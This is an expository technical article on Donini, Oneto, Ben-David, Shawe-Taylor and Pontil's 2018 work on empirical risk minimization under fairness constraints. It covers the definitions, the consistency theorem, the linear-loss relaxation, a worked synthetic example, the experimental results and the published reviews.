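# Empirical risk minimization under fairness constraints: the work of Donini, Oneto, Ben-David, Shawe-Taylor and Pontil

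## What does the paper mean by a fair classifier, and what does it guarantee?

Empirical risk minimization under fairness constraints is a way of training a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, so that it makes few mistakes overall and makes one kind of mistake about equally often in two groups of people. Michele Donini, Luca Oneto, Shai Ben-David, John Shawe-Taylor and Massimiliano Pontil proposed it in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*. They circulated a preprint in February 2018 and presented the paper that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In their opening example, a lender wants to use past credit scores to decide whether to offer someone credit, and the applicant's race or sex should not unfairly influence the decision. This requires defining "unfairly" and then working out whether a rule that is fair on the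 lender's past records will also be fair to new applicants.

### Loss, risk and equal opportunity

Suppose the lender has records of n past applicants. Each record contains a description x, such as credit history; a true label y, which is +1 if the applicant repaid and −1 if they defaulted; and a sensitive attribute s, such as sex or ethnicity, which should not unfairly influence the prediction. In the basic setting, s has two values, a and b. The description x may or may not include s. A model f turns x into a numerical score, and the lender approves the applicant if the score is above zero.

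A loss function scores one prediction against the true label. The simplest is the hard loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of a model, L(f), is its expected loss over the whole population, so under the hard loss the risk is the share of all applicants the model would get wrong. The lender can't compute the risk because it doesn't have records for the whole population, but it can compute the average loss on its n records. This average is the empirical risk, L̂(f), where the hat marks a quantity that comes from data. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the model with the lowest empirical risk from a set F of candidate models.

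Plain ERM counts all mistakes equally, whichever group they affect, so mistakes on a small group add little to the total. Donini and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which only 200 of 3,200 training examples are positive cases from group b. Rejecting all 200 would add just over six percentage points to a model's training error, and a standard method trained on these data does tend to reject them.

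The notion of fairness that the paper starts from is equal opportunity, which comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It concerns only the people whose true label is positive, here the applicants who would repay. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity if it approves them at the same rate in every group:

TPRᵃ(f) = TPRᵇ(f)

Here TPRᵃ(f) is the true positive rate in group a, the probability that a creditworthy member of that group gets a score above zero, and TPRᵇ(f) is the same rate for group b. The absolute gap between the two is the difference of equal opportunity, or DEO. If the lender approves 800 of 1,000 creditworthy applicants in group a and 140 of 200 in group b, the rates are 0.80 and 0.70 and the DEO is 0.10. Equal opportunity does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default. Hardt and colleagues' stricter criterion,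 equalized odds, also requires the false positive rates to match.

Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among deserving applicants, those who will repay. The obvious alternative is demographic parity, which requires both groups to receive loans at the same overall rate. Hardt and colleagues thought it seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy it by approving the qualified applicants in one group and a random selection from the other, as long as the percentages matched. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even an ideal lender who gives loans to exactly those who will repay, whereas equal opportunity always allows a perfect predictor.

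Whether that is a merit depends on the labels. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that if the sensitive attribute has unfairly influenced the recorded outcomes, a model that predicts those outcomes perfectly will pass any test of equal error rates while reproducing the unfairness. Their example is COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American courts use before trial. Police patrol some neighbourhoods far more heavily than others, so arrest records partly reflect where police patrol. The warning is relevant to the 2018 paper because COMPAS is one of its five real datasets, and Oneto is one of its five authors.

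### ε-fairness

Donini and colleagues loosen equal opportunity in two respects at once: they allow any loss function in place of the count of mistakes, and they allow a small gap in place of exact equality. Write L⁺ᵃ(f) for the expected loss of f on the members of group a whose true label is positive, and L⁺ᵇ(f) for the same quantity in group b. Their Definition 1 is that, for a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, a model f is ε-fair if

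|L⁺ᵃ(f) − L⁺ᵇ(f)| ≤ ε

Equal opportunity drops out as a special case. The hard loss equals 1 when y f(x) ≤ 0, and for a positive case y is 1, so the loss is 1 exactly when the score is zero or below and the lender turns the applicant away. L⁺ᵃ(f) is then the share of creditworthy people in group a whom the lender rejects, which is one minus the true positive rate. In the difference L⁺ᵃ(f) − L⁺ᵇ(f) the ones cancel, and what remains, in absolute value, is the DEO. Setting ε = 0 forces the two rates to be equal. The lender with rates of 0.80 and 0.70 is 0.1-fair but not 0.05-fair. (The preprint by Donini and colleagues has y f(x) < 0 instead, so that a creditworthy applicant with a score of exactly zero counts as neither a mistake nor an approval and the identity can fail. The published version repairs this.)

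Other losses give other notions of fairness. Under the linear loss, (1 − y f(x))/2, a tolerance of zero means that the positive cases in the two groups have the same average score. Donini and colleagues impose this condition when they train a model.

The tolerance had appeared in earlier work. A NIPS reviewer of *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (2018) noted that Quadrianto and Sharmanska had used ε-fairness a year earlier without formally defining it. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, by Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), had also defined an "α-discriminatory" predictor as one whose true positive rates and false positive rates each differ between groups by at most α. The freedom to choose the loss is the more useful part of Definition 1.

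The definition extends easily to equalized odds by also requiring the gap in expected loss between groups to be at most ε among negative cases. The preprint suggested that it could also be extended to "other fairness measures" in general. Another reviewer objected that the extension works only for measures based on conditional probabilities, and the published text includes that qualification. For more than two groups, with ε = 0, Donini and colleagues require the average loss on positive cases to be the same in all k groups, which gives k − 1 equations.

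With a definition in hand, the learning problem is to find the model in F with the lowest risk among those that are ε-fair:

minimize L(f) over f in F, subject to |L⁺ᵃ(f) − L⁺ᵇ(f)| ≤ ε

Call its solution f∗, the best fair model in the set. It matters that the constraint comes with an objective, since Hardt and colleagues observed that a constant predictor, one that rejects everybody, already satisfies their criteria. But every quantity in this problem refers to the whole population. Donini and colleagues therefore put averages over the training data in place of the expectations and call the result fair empirical risk minimization, or FERM:

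minimize L̂(f) over f in F, subject to |L̂⁺ᵃ(f) − L̂⁺ᵇ(f)| ≤ ε̂

Its solution is f̂. The tolerance is also written with a hat, because the right tolerance for the sample differs from the one the lender wants for the population. Woodworth and colleagues give a simple reason not to insist on exact equality in a sample. If one group has two positive cases and the other has three, the true positive rate can only be 0, ½ or 1 in the first and 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 in the second, so a classifier can equalize the rates only by approving all the positive cases or none. The same problem can occur in large samples. If one group has 1,000 positive cases and the other has 201, the only rates they can share are still 0 and 1.

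### Theorem 1

The paper's main theoretical result concerns how close f̂ comes to f∗. It rests on one assumption, uniform convergence, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical and true risks of every model in F simultaneously differ by at most B(δ, n, F), which goes to zero as n grows. Whether this holds depends on how rich F is. If F contained every conceivable rule, some model would fit the records perfectly and fail on everyone else, so no useful bound could hold. For a bounded family of linear models, including those that use kernel-defined features, and a loss that does not change too abruptly with the score, B shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

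Let n⁺ᵃ and n⁺ᵇ be the numbers of positive training cases in the two groups. Theorem 1 prescribes a looser tolerance for the sample than for the population:

ε̂ = ε + B(δ, n⁺ᵃ, F) + B(δ, n⁺ᵇ, F)

With that choice, both of the following hold with probability at least 1 − 6δ:

L(f̂) − L(f∗) ≤ 2B(δ, n, F)

|L⁺ᵃ(f̂) − L⁺ᵇ(f̂)| ≤ ε + 2[B(δ, n⁺ᵃ, F) + B(δ, n⁺ᵇ, F)]

The model f̂ that FERM selects is nearly as accurate as f∗, the best fair model in F, and it is nearly ε-fair on the population. The extra terms in the bounds vanish as the data grow, so Donini and colleagues call FERM consistent in both risk and fairness. The risk bound limits only how much less accurate f̂ can be than f∗. Because the sample constraint is looser than the population constraint, f̂ may turn out more accurate than f∗ but with a somewhat wider gap between the groups.

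The short proof first applies uniform convergence to the positive cases of each group separately. For every model in F, the average loss in group a is within B(δ, n⁺ᵃ, F) of its true value, and likewise in group b. The gap between the groups in the sample therefore differs from the true gap by at most the sum of the two bounds.

Loosening the tolerance by that same sum therefore keeps f∗ within the sample constraint. Its true gap is at most ε, so its gap in the sample is at most ε̂. The theorem needs the looser tolerance for this step, because otherwise an unlucky sample could make the best fair model look unfair, and the procedure would reject it.

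The excess risk of f̂, which is L(f̂) − L(f∗), is the sum of three pieces. The first is L(f̂) − L̂(f̂), the amount by which the true risk of f̂ exceeds its empirical risk. The middle piece, L̂(f̂) − L̂(f∗), compares the two models on the training data. The last is L̂(f∗) − L(f∗), the amount by which the empirical risk of f∗ exceeds its true risk.

The middle piece cannot be positive, because f̂ has the lowest empirical risk of all the models that meet the sample constraint, and f∗ is one of them. Each outer piece is the difference between the true and empirical risk of a single model, so it is at most B(δ, n, F). This proves the first inequality. For the second, the gap of f̂ in the sample is at most ε̂, and its true gap can exceed its sample gap by at most the sum of the two group bounds. Since ε̂ already includes these bounds once, they appear with a factor of two. The argument uses three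 events, each of which fails with probability at most δ, so both inequalities hold with probability at least 1 − 3δ, although the paper states the more cautious 1 − 6δ.

Donini and colleagues put no numbers into the theorem, but the sizes of their synthetic training set can illustrate it. The set has 3,200 examples, including 1,000 positive cases in group a and 200 in group b. If B is exactly 1/√n, the group terms are 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032 and 1/√200 ≈ 0.071. The tolerance therefore rises by about 0.10, and the theorem guarantees a gap of at most about ε + 0.20. The excess risk is at most 2/√3,200, or about 0.035. A lender who wanted no gap (ε = 0) would have to allow a gap of about ten percentage points in training, and the theorem would guarantee a gap of at most about twenty.

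The smaller group accounts for most of this. The table shows the same calculation with more data on one side or the other.

| Positives in a | Positives in b | Added to the tolerance | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.10 | ε + 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.08 | ε + 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.06 | ε + 0.13 |

Adding 800 positive cases from group b tightens the guarantee more than adding 9,000 from group a. While group b stays at 200 positive cases, no amount of data about group a can bring the guarantee below ε + 0.14. Woodworth and colleagues find the same bottleneck in their own bounds, call it unavoidable, and give it as a reason to collect data on minorities.

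Taking B as 1/√n is also generous. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for an average of independent quantities between 0 and 1, gives about 1.7/√n for a single model fixed in advance, if the theorem is to hold with 95 percent probability. That makes the guaranteed gap about ε + 0.34, without accounting for the search through a whole set of models. For samples of this size, the theorem is better evidence that FERM's general approach is sound than that any particular trained model is fair.

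Woodworth and colleagues had already analysed ERM with a loosened constraint, for the hard loss and equalized odds, and proved bounds of much the same form. They also showed that the fairness bound for this procedure has to depend on F, because for some sets of models and some populations, the unfairness of the selected classifier grows with the complexity of the set. They therefore hold back half the data and use it to adjust the trained classifier's decisions group by group, partly at random, after which the bound on the gap no longer depends on F. FERM has no such second stage. One of the NIPS reviewers described the theory in the 2018 paper as "mostly standard calculations from learning theory", which seems right. The paper does show that the argument holds for any loss with uniform convergence, whereas the earlier result covered only the hard loss.

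### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee of low risk relative to the best fair model does not cover the main experiments, because Donini and colleagues set the tolerance to zero instead of the value the theorem prescribes. They did this "in order to simplify the hyperparameter selection procedure". The proof needs f∗ to satisfy the fairness constraint on the sample, but even a model with no gap on the population will usually show a small one in a sample, and a zero tolerance excludes it. The middle term of the excess risk can then be positive, and the theorem does not limit its size. Theorem 1 would cover these experiments only if ε were negative, about −0.10 with the synthetic sample sizes, and a negative tolerance has no meaning.

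The fairness part of the guarantee holds up better. If the gap in the sample is zero, uniform convergence still keeps the true gap below the sum of the two group bounds. In the illustration that sum is about 0.10, half of what the theorem allows. But this applies only to the loss used in the constraint, which in the experiments is the linear loss. There, the argument bounds half the difference in average scores, not the DEO.

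Theorem 1 applies to the exact minimizer f̂ for whichever loss one chooses, but it gives no method for computing f̂. This is a serious gap for the hard loss, the one that yields equal opportunity. That loss jumps between 0 and 1, so a small change to the model usually alters nothing and occasionally flips a decision, which leaves an optimizer no slope to follow. Donini and colleagues call the problem "difficult nonconvex nonsmooth" and do not try to solve it. A result by Woodworth and colleagues suggests that a cleverer algorithm would not help much, at least for equalized odds. Under a standard assumption about the hardness of a problem in logic, any method guaranteed to come within a modest margin of the best non-discriminatory linear classifier, in hinge loss and fairness together, needs exponential time in the worst case. The hinge loss is a convex substitute for the hard loss and normally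 makes such problems easy to solve, but the fairness condition on the decisions makes this one hard again.

The models that Donini and colleagues train minimize the hinge loss under a constraint on the linear loss. The reasoning behind Theorem 1 can cover this pair of losses, but its conclusion is then about hinge loss and average scores, while the lender cares about wrong decisions and approval rates. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues make this criticism in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (2019). They write that the 2018 consistency results need restrictive assumptions on the set of models, and that it is unclear how results about convex approximations relate to the original problem of misclassification. Oneto and Pontil also co-wrote that paper.

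## How is the fairness constraint turned into a problem that can be solved?

The jumps in the hard loss make the FERM problem non-convex. A minimization problem is convex if its objective never curves downward and the average of any two permitted models is also a permitted model. In a convex problem, any local minimum is also the overall minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill will find it.

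Equal opportunity does not meet the condition on averages, because two models can satisfy it when their average does not. Suppose the lender's records contain one creditworthy applicant from each group, with features (1, 0) in group a and (0, 1) in group b. A linear model with weights w = (w₁, w₂) gives them the scores w₁ and w₂. The model with weights (3, 1) approves both applicants and the model with weights (−1, −3) rejects both, so each has a DEO of 0. The model with the average weights, (1, −1), approves the applicant from group a and rejects the one from group b, so its DEO is 1.

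Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, tried keeping the approval rates in the constraint, with a zero-or-one variable for each person's decision, but commercial solvers were "prohibitively slow except for very small data sets". Donini and colleagues instead replace the hard loss with the hinge loss in the objective and the linear loss in the constraint.

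### From equal approval rates to equal average scores

The hinge loss is usually max{0, 1 − y f(x)}. It is zero when the score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1, and it grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction from there. It is convex. It is also never lower than the hard loss, so a model with a small hinge loss makes few mistakes.

The constraint limits how much either group's loss can exceed the other's. The hinge loss would not work here because the constraint subtracts one group's loss from the other's in each direction, and subtracting a convex function generally destroys convexity. The linear loss, (1 − y f(x))/2, avoids this problem because a difference of linear functions is still linear. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, point out that a single convex stand-in leads to a "convex-concave" problem, for which only heuristic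 methods of finding local optima are known. They use a convex function for one direction and a concave one for the other.

The linear loss for a positive case with score f(x) is (1 − f(x))/2. If the positive training cases in the two groups have average scores mᵃ and mᵇ, their average losses are (1 − mᵃ)/2 and (1 − mᵇ)/2, so the gap between these losses is ½|mᵃ − mᵇ|.

Donini and colleagues work with models of the form f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. Here φ(x) is a list of features computed from x, which in the simplest case is x itself, and the brackets denote an inner product: multiply each feature by its weight and add up. For such a model, the average score of a group is the score of its average member. If uᵃ and uᵇ are the average feature vectors of the positive cases in the two groups, and u = uᵃ − uᵇ, then mᵃ − mᵇ = ⟨w, u⟩. The training problem becomes

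minimize Σ ℓ(⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩, yᵢ) + λ‖w‖² over w, subject to |⟨w, u⟩| ≤ ε

The term λ‖w‖² penalizes large weights. With the hinge loss as ℓ, this is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, with one linear constraint added. (The factor of ½ has disappeared, so ε is twice the tolerance on the linear loss. At ε = 0, the value in the main experiments, this makes no difference.)

When ε = 0, w must be orthogonal to u, so moving an applicant along u does not change the score. The vector u points from the average deserving applicant in group b to the average deserving applicant in group a. In the two-applicant example, u is (1, −1) and the constraint is w₁ = w₂. This is a straight line, so the average of two permitted models is also permitted. But the line excludes the weights (3, 1), which approve both applicants and are perfectly fair by the original definition.

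Olfat and Aswani had already derived the linear constraint for demographic parity. They noted that it extends to equal opportunity when restricted to positive cases, and found it equivalent to a constraint that Zafar and colleagues had proposed. They called it "fairly weak" because it matches only the groups' average scores, and added a constraint that also matches the spread of the scores. This added constraint makes the problem non-convex again.

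Donini and colleagues write that matching second-order moments leads to non-convex methods, citing Woodworth and colleagues as an example. The description fits Olfat and Aswani's method better. Woodworth and colleagues propose a condition on the covariances between the score, the group and the label. For a linear model, this condition is a single linear constraint, so the problem stays convex if the loss is convex. They prove that the condition is equivalent to equalized odds for linear models when the features, group and label are jointly Gaussian, though not in general.

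### A fair kernel and a fair set of features

There are two ways to build the orthogonality constraint into existing software. One changes the kernel. A kernel κ(x, t) = ⟨φ(x), φ(t)⟩ gives the inner product of two applicants' features without computing the features themselves, which allows an SVM to use very many of them. Let P be the projection onto the direction u, so that (I − P)φ(x) is what remains of an applicant's features after removing the part that lies along u. If w is orthogonal to u, the removed part never contributed to the score. Conversely, an ordinary SVM trained on the remaining features will find weights with no component along u, since such a component would raise ‖w‖² without changing any score. An ordinary SVM with the following kernel therefore solves the constrained problem:

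κ̃(x, t) = κ(x, t) − ⟨φ(x), u⟩⟨φ(t), u⟩ / ‖u‖²

The inner product ⟨φ(x), u⟩ is the average of κ(x, xᵢ) over the positive cases in group a minus the average over those in group b, so the original kernel is enough to compute everything. The full formula in the preprint's supplement includes the factor for x but omits the matching factor for t. This is an error, because swapping x and t then changes the result, which cannot happen with an inner product.

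Donini and colleagues' code, *ferm.py*, solves a different problem from the one derived in their supplement. SVM solvers usually work on a dual problem, which has a multiplier αᵢ for each training example. The code adds an equation to the dual that forces Σ αᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ) to be orthogonal to u. The dual in the supplement instead projects this sum with I − P, without restricting the multipliers in this way. The two objectives agree wherever the extra equation holds, but the code searches only among multipliers that satisfy it, and the best ones will usually lie elsewhere. The code's weights therefore satisfy the fairness constraint but are not in general the most accurate weights that do.

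The other way applies to linear models with ε = 0, and it changes only the data. Choose a feature i for which uᵢ is not zero and solve ⟨w, u⟩ = 0 for its weight, which gives wᵢ = −Σ wⱼuⱼ/uᵢ, summing over all the other features j. Putting this back into f(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ and collecting terms gives a linear model in the new features

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ uⱼ/uᵢ, for every j other than i

The transformed data has one fewer feature, and every linear model in the new features satisfies the constraint. A lender can use the transformed data with any program that trains linear models. With k groups, each of the k − 1 constraints can remove a feature.

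The preprint gives the fraction upside down, as uᵢ/uⱼ. A NIPS reviewer asked whether it should be uⱼ/uᵢ, and the proceedings version corrects it. Donini and colleagues choose the feature i with the largest |uᵢ|, and the reviewer also asked whether this choice matters. Any feature with a nonzero uᵢ leads to the same set of models, and choosing the largest keeps every ratio between −1 and 1. The choice can still affect which model the training selects, because the penalty on large weights no longer includes wᵢ.

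If x includes the sensitive attribute, that attribute can be the feature to remove. Amazon's *Fairness Linear Learner in SageMaker*, an example notebook for its machine learning service, removes sex, coded as 0 for women and 1 for men. The entry of u for sex is 0 − 1 = −1, so the transformation leaves women's features unchanged and adds u to men's. In a linear model this shifts every man's score by the same amount, which is equivalent to setting different thresholds for men and women. A lender using this version must know each applicant's sex when making a decision. If x does not include the sensitive attribute, the lender needs that attribute only for training.

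### The synthetic data worked by hand

Donini and colleagues test the method on random draws from four two-dimensional Gaussian distributions. They do not calculate the result by hand, but this is easy to do using the population means.

| Group and label | Mean | Variance of each feature | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, positive | (−1, −1) | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| a, negative | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 1,000 |
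| b, positive | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 200 |
| b, negative | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The difference between the two groups' positive means is u = (−1.5, −0.5). The first entry is larger in absolute value, so the preprocessing step removes x₁ and leaves the single feature x₂ − x₁/3. The positive cases in group a average −1 + 1/3 = −2/3 on this feature, and those in group b average −0.5 − 0.5/3 = −2/3, so the averages are equal, as the constraint requires. The preprint has the fraction upside down, which would give x₂ − 3x₁, on which the positive cases average 2 in group a and −2 in group b.

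Negative cases have higher values of the new feature, so the fair rule with a threshold of zero approves anyone for whom x₂ − x₁/3 is below 0. The new feature has 10/9 times the variance of the original features, which gives standard deviations of 0.94 in group a and 0.75 in group b. The threshold is 0.667 above the mean for positive cases, which is 0.667/0.943 = 0.71 standard deviations in group a and 0.667/0.745 = 0.89 in group b. Under the normal distribution, the true positive rates are therefore 0.76 and 0.81. The next table compares this rule with two others. The accuracies weight the four distributions by their numbers of training examples.

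| Approve if | True positive rate, a | True positive rate, b | DEO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ < 0 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 88% |
| x₂ − x₁/3 < 0 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 74% |
| x₂ − 0.225x₁ < 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 77% |

The simple rule in the top row separates group a well but approves only half the positive cases in group b. The linear constraint removes most of this gap between the groups but lowers accuracy by about 14 percentage points. A small gap remains because the positive cases in group b cluster more tightly around the shared average, so more of them fall on the approved side. If the variances were equal, the positive cases in both groups would have the same distribution on the new feature, and the gap would vanish at every threshold. With the actual variances, the gap is at most 0.06 at any threshold.

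### Proposition 1 and the size of the error

Gaussian groups are a favourable case, since in general two groups can have equal average scores but very unequal approval rates. If four creditworthy applicants in group a all score 1, while four in group b score 7, −1, −1 and −1, both groups average 1, but the lender approves everyone in group a and only one of the four in group b. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, in which the linear measure is 0 and the true gap in approval rates is 0.25.

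Proposition 1 bounds this error. Let rᵃ be the average of sign(f(x)) over the positive training cases in group a, counting +1 for an approval and −1 for a rejection, and define rᵇ in the same way. The true positive rate is (1 + rᵃ)/2 in group a, so the DEO on the training data is ½|rᵃ − rᵇ|. The proposition uses a quantity Δ̂ that measures how far average scores are from average signs:

Δ̂ = ½(|rᵃ − mᵃ| + |rᵇ − mᵇ|)

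It then states that

DEO ≤ ½|mᵃ − mᵇ| + Δ̂

To prove this, write the difference in average signs as

rᵃ − rᵇ = (mᵃ − mᵇ) + (rᵃ − mᵃ) − (rᵇ − mᵇ)

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and halving both sides gives the result. When ε = 0, the term ½|mᵃ − mᵇ| disappears and Δ̂ alone bounds the DEO. Like the constraint, the bound concerns the training data, so extending it to new applicants still requires an argument like that of Theorem 1.

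In the Gaussian example, suppose the model is f = x₁/3 − x₂, which reverses the sign of the new feature so that high scores mean approval. The average score is 0.67 in both groups, but the average sign of the score is 0.52 in one group and 0.63 in the other. Δ̂ is therefore about 0.09, which is larger than the true gap of 0.05.

Doubling f leaves the sign of every score unchanged, so every decision stays the same, and so does the DEO. But the average score rises to 1.33, and Δ̂ rises to about 0.76. Multiplying f by 0.9 puts the average score, 0.60, between the two average signs, and Δ̂ falls to 0.05, exactly the true gap. The quality of the bound depends on the scale of the scores, which is unrelated to fairness. In training, the scale depends on the balance between the hinge loss, which pushes the scores of positive cases up to 1, and the penalty λ‖w‖², which shrinks all scores.

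*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) finds that points with very large scores can also widen the gap between a linear stand-in of this kind and the fairness measure it replaces. On Adult and COMPAS, two of the datasets in the 2018 paper, more than 5 percent of points had such scores, and the classifier classified almost all of those points as positive.

Donini and colleagues emphasize that users can check whether Δ̂ is small, and on their own datasets it is a few hundredths. But computing Δ̂ requires the average signs, which give the true positive rates, so anyone who can compute Δ̂ can compute the training DEO directly and doesn't need a bound on it. The proposition is more useful for explaining when the linear constraint works. Average scores have to be close to average signs, or at least differ from them by about the same amount in both groups.

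### What the proposition leaves open about accuracy

Proposition 1 also states that a model's error rate on the training data is at most its average hinge loss. As printed, this is false, because Donini and colleagues define the hinge loss as max{0, (1 − y f(x))/2}, which is half the usual hinge. A model that gives everyone a score of zero has a hard loss of 1 on every case but a hinge loss of only ½ under this definition. The statement becomes true with the usual hinge, or with a factor of 2 on the right-hand side of the inequality. The mistake does not affect the method, because the SVM in the supplement uses the usual hinge.

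The corrected statement bounds the error of a model whose hinge loss is small, but it still leaves a larger gap, because it does not compare that error with the error of the best fair classifier, which Donini and colleagues call their "final goal". When the data are noisy, even the lowest possible hinge loss may be large, which makes the bound uninformative. Another NIPS reviewer asked for calibration results like those Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe had proved for ordinary classification. Such results relate a model's excess error to its excess loss under a convex stand-in.

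The Gaussian example shows that the two classifiers can differ even with unlimited data. If the threshold is zero, the only linear models that satisfy the constraint are multiples of x₁/3 − x₂, so the convex method can only return the rule that is 74 percent accurate. The rule in the last row of the table, which is also linear and has the same threshold, is 77 percent accurate and has no gap in true positive rates. The linear constraint rules it out because the average scores of its positive cases differ, at 0.77 in group a and 0.61 in group b.

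## Does the method produce fair classifiers in practice?

Training with ε = 0 makes the average scores of the two groups' positive cases equal on the training data. Only experiments can show whether the groups' true positive rates are also close for new people, and whether the classifier is still useful.

### The 2018 experiments

Donini and colleagues tested the method on five public datasets. The tasks are to detect irregular heartbeats (Arrhythmia, 452 people), predict reoffending (COMPAS, 6,172), predict an income above $50,000 (Adult, 45,222), classify borrowers as good or bad credit risks (German, 1,700) and predict whether someone has ever used heroin (Drug, 1,885). The groups compared are men and women in Arrhythmia and Adult, white people and everyone else in COMPAS and Drug, and foreigners and non-foreigners in German.

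Some of an SVM's settings are not learned in training. One is the strength of the penalty on large weights, for which Donini and colleagues tried 30 values. Another is the width of the RBF kernel, which compares people by distance and lets the SVM draw curved boundaries. They chose the settings by 10-fold cross-validation, in which they split the training data into ten parts, trained on nine, measured the result on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once. The usual practice is then to pick the most accurate combination of settings. Their "novel validation procedure", or NVP, instead keeps every combination with accuracy above 90 percent of the best and picks the one with the lowest DEO.

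They also tuned a plain SVM with the NVP to see how much fairness comes from the choice of settings alone. The other comparison methods were Hardt and colleagues' method, which adjusts a trained classifier's decisions separately for each group, and Zafar and colleagues' method, which trains a linear classifier under a different approximation of equal opportunity. The table gives test accuracy followed by DEO for kernel SVMs when x includes the sensitive attribute. Except on Adult, the figures are averages over ten repetitions.

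| Dataset | SVM tuned for accuracy | SVM with NVP | Hardt and colleagues | Fair SVM with NVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.79 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.13 | 0.74 / 0.07 | 0.79 / 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 / 0.18 | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.08 | 0.73 / 0.05 |
| Adult | 0.84 / 0.18 | 0.82 / 0.14 | 0.82 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.01 |
| German | 0.74 / 0.12 | 0.74 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.11 | 0.73 / 0.05 |
| Drug | 0.82 / 0.45 | 0.81 / 0.38 | 0.75 / 0.14 | 0.80 / 0.07 |

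The fair SVM has the lowest DEO on every dataset and loses at most three percentage points of accuracy. Most of the improvement comes from the constraint, since the NVP alone improves the plain SVM only slightly. The gains are smaller when x does not include the sensitive attribute. On the Drug dataset, for example, the DEO falls from 0.22 to 0.10 without it.

Zafar and colleagues' method sometimes reached a lower DEO, but with much lower accuracy. On Drug, with the sensitive attribute in x, its DEO was 0.02 and its accuracy 69 percent, against 0.05 and 79 percent for the fair linear model. Hardt and colleagues' method raised the DEO of a linear SVM on COMPAS from 0.15 to 0.21. A method designed to equalize true positive rates should not do that on a dataset of this size, so the comparison with it deserves some caution.

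Because the linear version of FERM changes only the data, it also works with the Lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to exactly zero. On Arrhythmia, a Lasso tuned for accuracy used about 23 of the 279 features, with an accuracy of 0.79 and a DEO of 0.11. Tuning with the NVP lowered the accuracy to 0.74 and the DEO to 0.07, and adding the fairness step gave an accuracy of 0.77 and a DEO of 0.03. When Donini and colleagues halved the training data, the accuracy-tuned Lasso's DEO rose to 0.15, while the fair version's stayed at 0.03.

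Donini and colleagues also measured Δ̂, which bounds the training DEO when ε = 0. It ranged from 0.02 on synthetic data to 0.06 on the Adult dataset. On the Drug dataset it was 0.03, but the fair models' test DEO was between 0.05 and 0.10. Some of the remaining unfairness on Drug therefore probably comes from generalizing from the training data to new people, which Δ̂ does not cover.

### Comparison with a constant prediction

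A constant prediction has a DEO of zero, so a low DEO is impressive only if the classifier is clearly more accurate than a constant prediction. The 2018 paper does not make this comparison. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) reports that always predicting the more common label is right about 76 percent of the time on Adult and 70 percent on German.

On Adult, the fair linear model without the sensitive attribute has a DEO of 0.01 and an accuracy of 75 percent, so it is no more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. The fair kernel model without the attribute manages 77 percent. Only the fair kernel model that uses the attribute, at 81 percent, is clearly better than the constant. On German, the fair linear models are 69 percent accurate and the fair kernel models 73 percent. (The two papers may have used different versions of German, since Lohaus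 and colleagues count 1,000 records in it.)

Accuracy alone cannot show that a model is close to constant, because a model can approve many people and be wrong about half of them. The true positive rates would show this, but Donini and colleagues report only the difference between them. A small Δ̂ does not rule out a constant model, because if everyone scores −1, the average scores equal the average signs and Δ̂ is zero.

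The NVP makes it more likely that a constant prediction is selected. The best accuracy in the table for Adult is 0.84, so the cut-off for the shortlist is 90 percent of that, or 0.756. A constant prediction with 76 percent accuracy would just pass, and because its DEO is zero, it would then be chosen over any useful model with a nonzero DEO. For the linear models without the sensitive attribute, the best reported accuracy is 0.78, so the cut-off is lower, at about 0.70.

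The choice of datasets also limits the conclusions. Donini and colleagues kept only datasets on which an SVM tuned with the NVP had a DEO above 0.1, which excluded Diabetes, Heart, SAT, PSU-Chile and SOEP. This is a sensible way to find unfairness to correct, but it doesn't show how much the constraint reduces accuracy where the gap is already small. It may also exaggerate the improvement a little. On German, the DEO of the linear SVM had a standard deviation of 0.10 across repetitions, and a dataset that qualified partly by chance would tend to have a smaller gap when retested, even without a constraint.

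### The NeurIPS reviews

NeurIPS published four reviews of the paper by Donini and colleagues. The first reviewer called the formulation a valuable contribution and praised the mix of theory and application. After reading the rebuttal and the other reviews, this reviewer was still convinced of the paper's novelty and kept the same score.

The second reviewer liked the simple geometry and found the experiments convincing, but thought Quadrianto and Sharmanska had already addressed the main idea in 2017. Their method matches whole distributions across groups, while the linear loss matches only averages. The rebuttal made the reviewer more confident in recommending acceptance.

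The third reviewer was not persuaded that the paper was novel enough for the conference, and thought the linear loss limited its impact because most practical fairness problems do not have linear solutions. The reviewer had also asked for comparisons with closely related papers. The authors replied that they considered those papers less complete than their own, and the reviewer objected that this did not answer the request.

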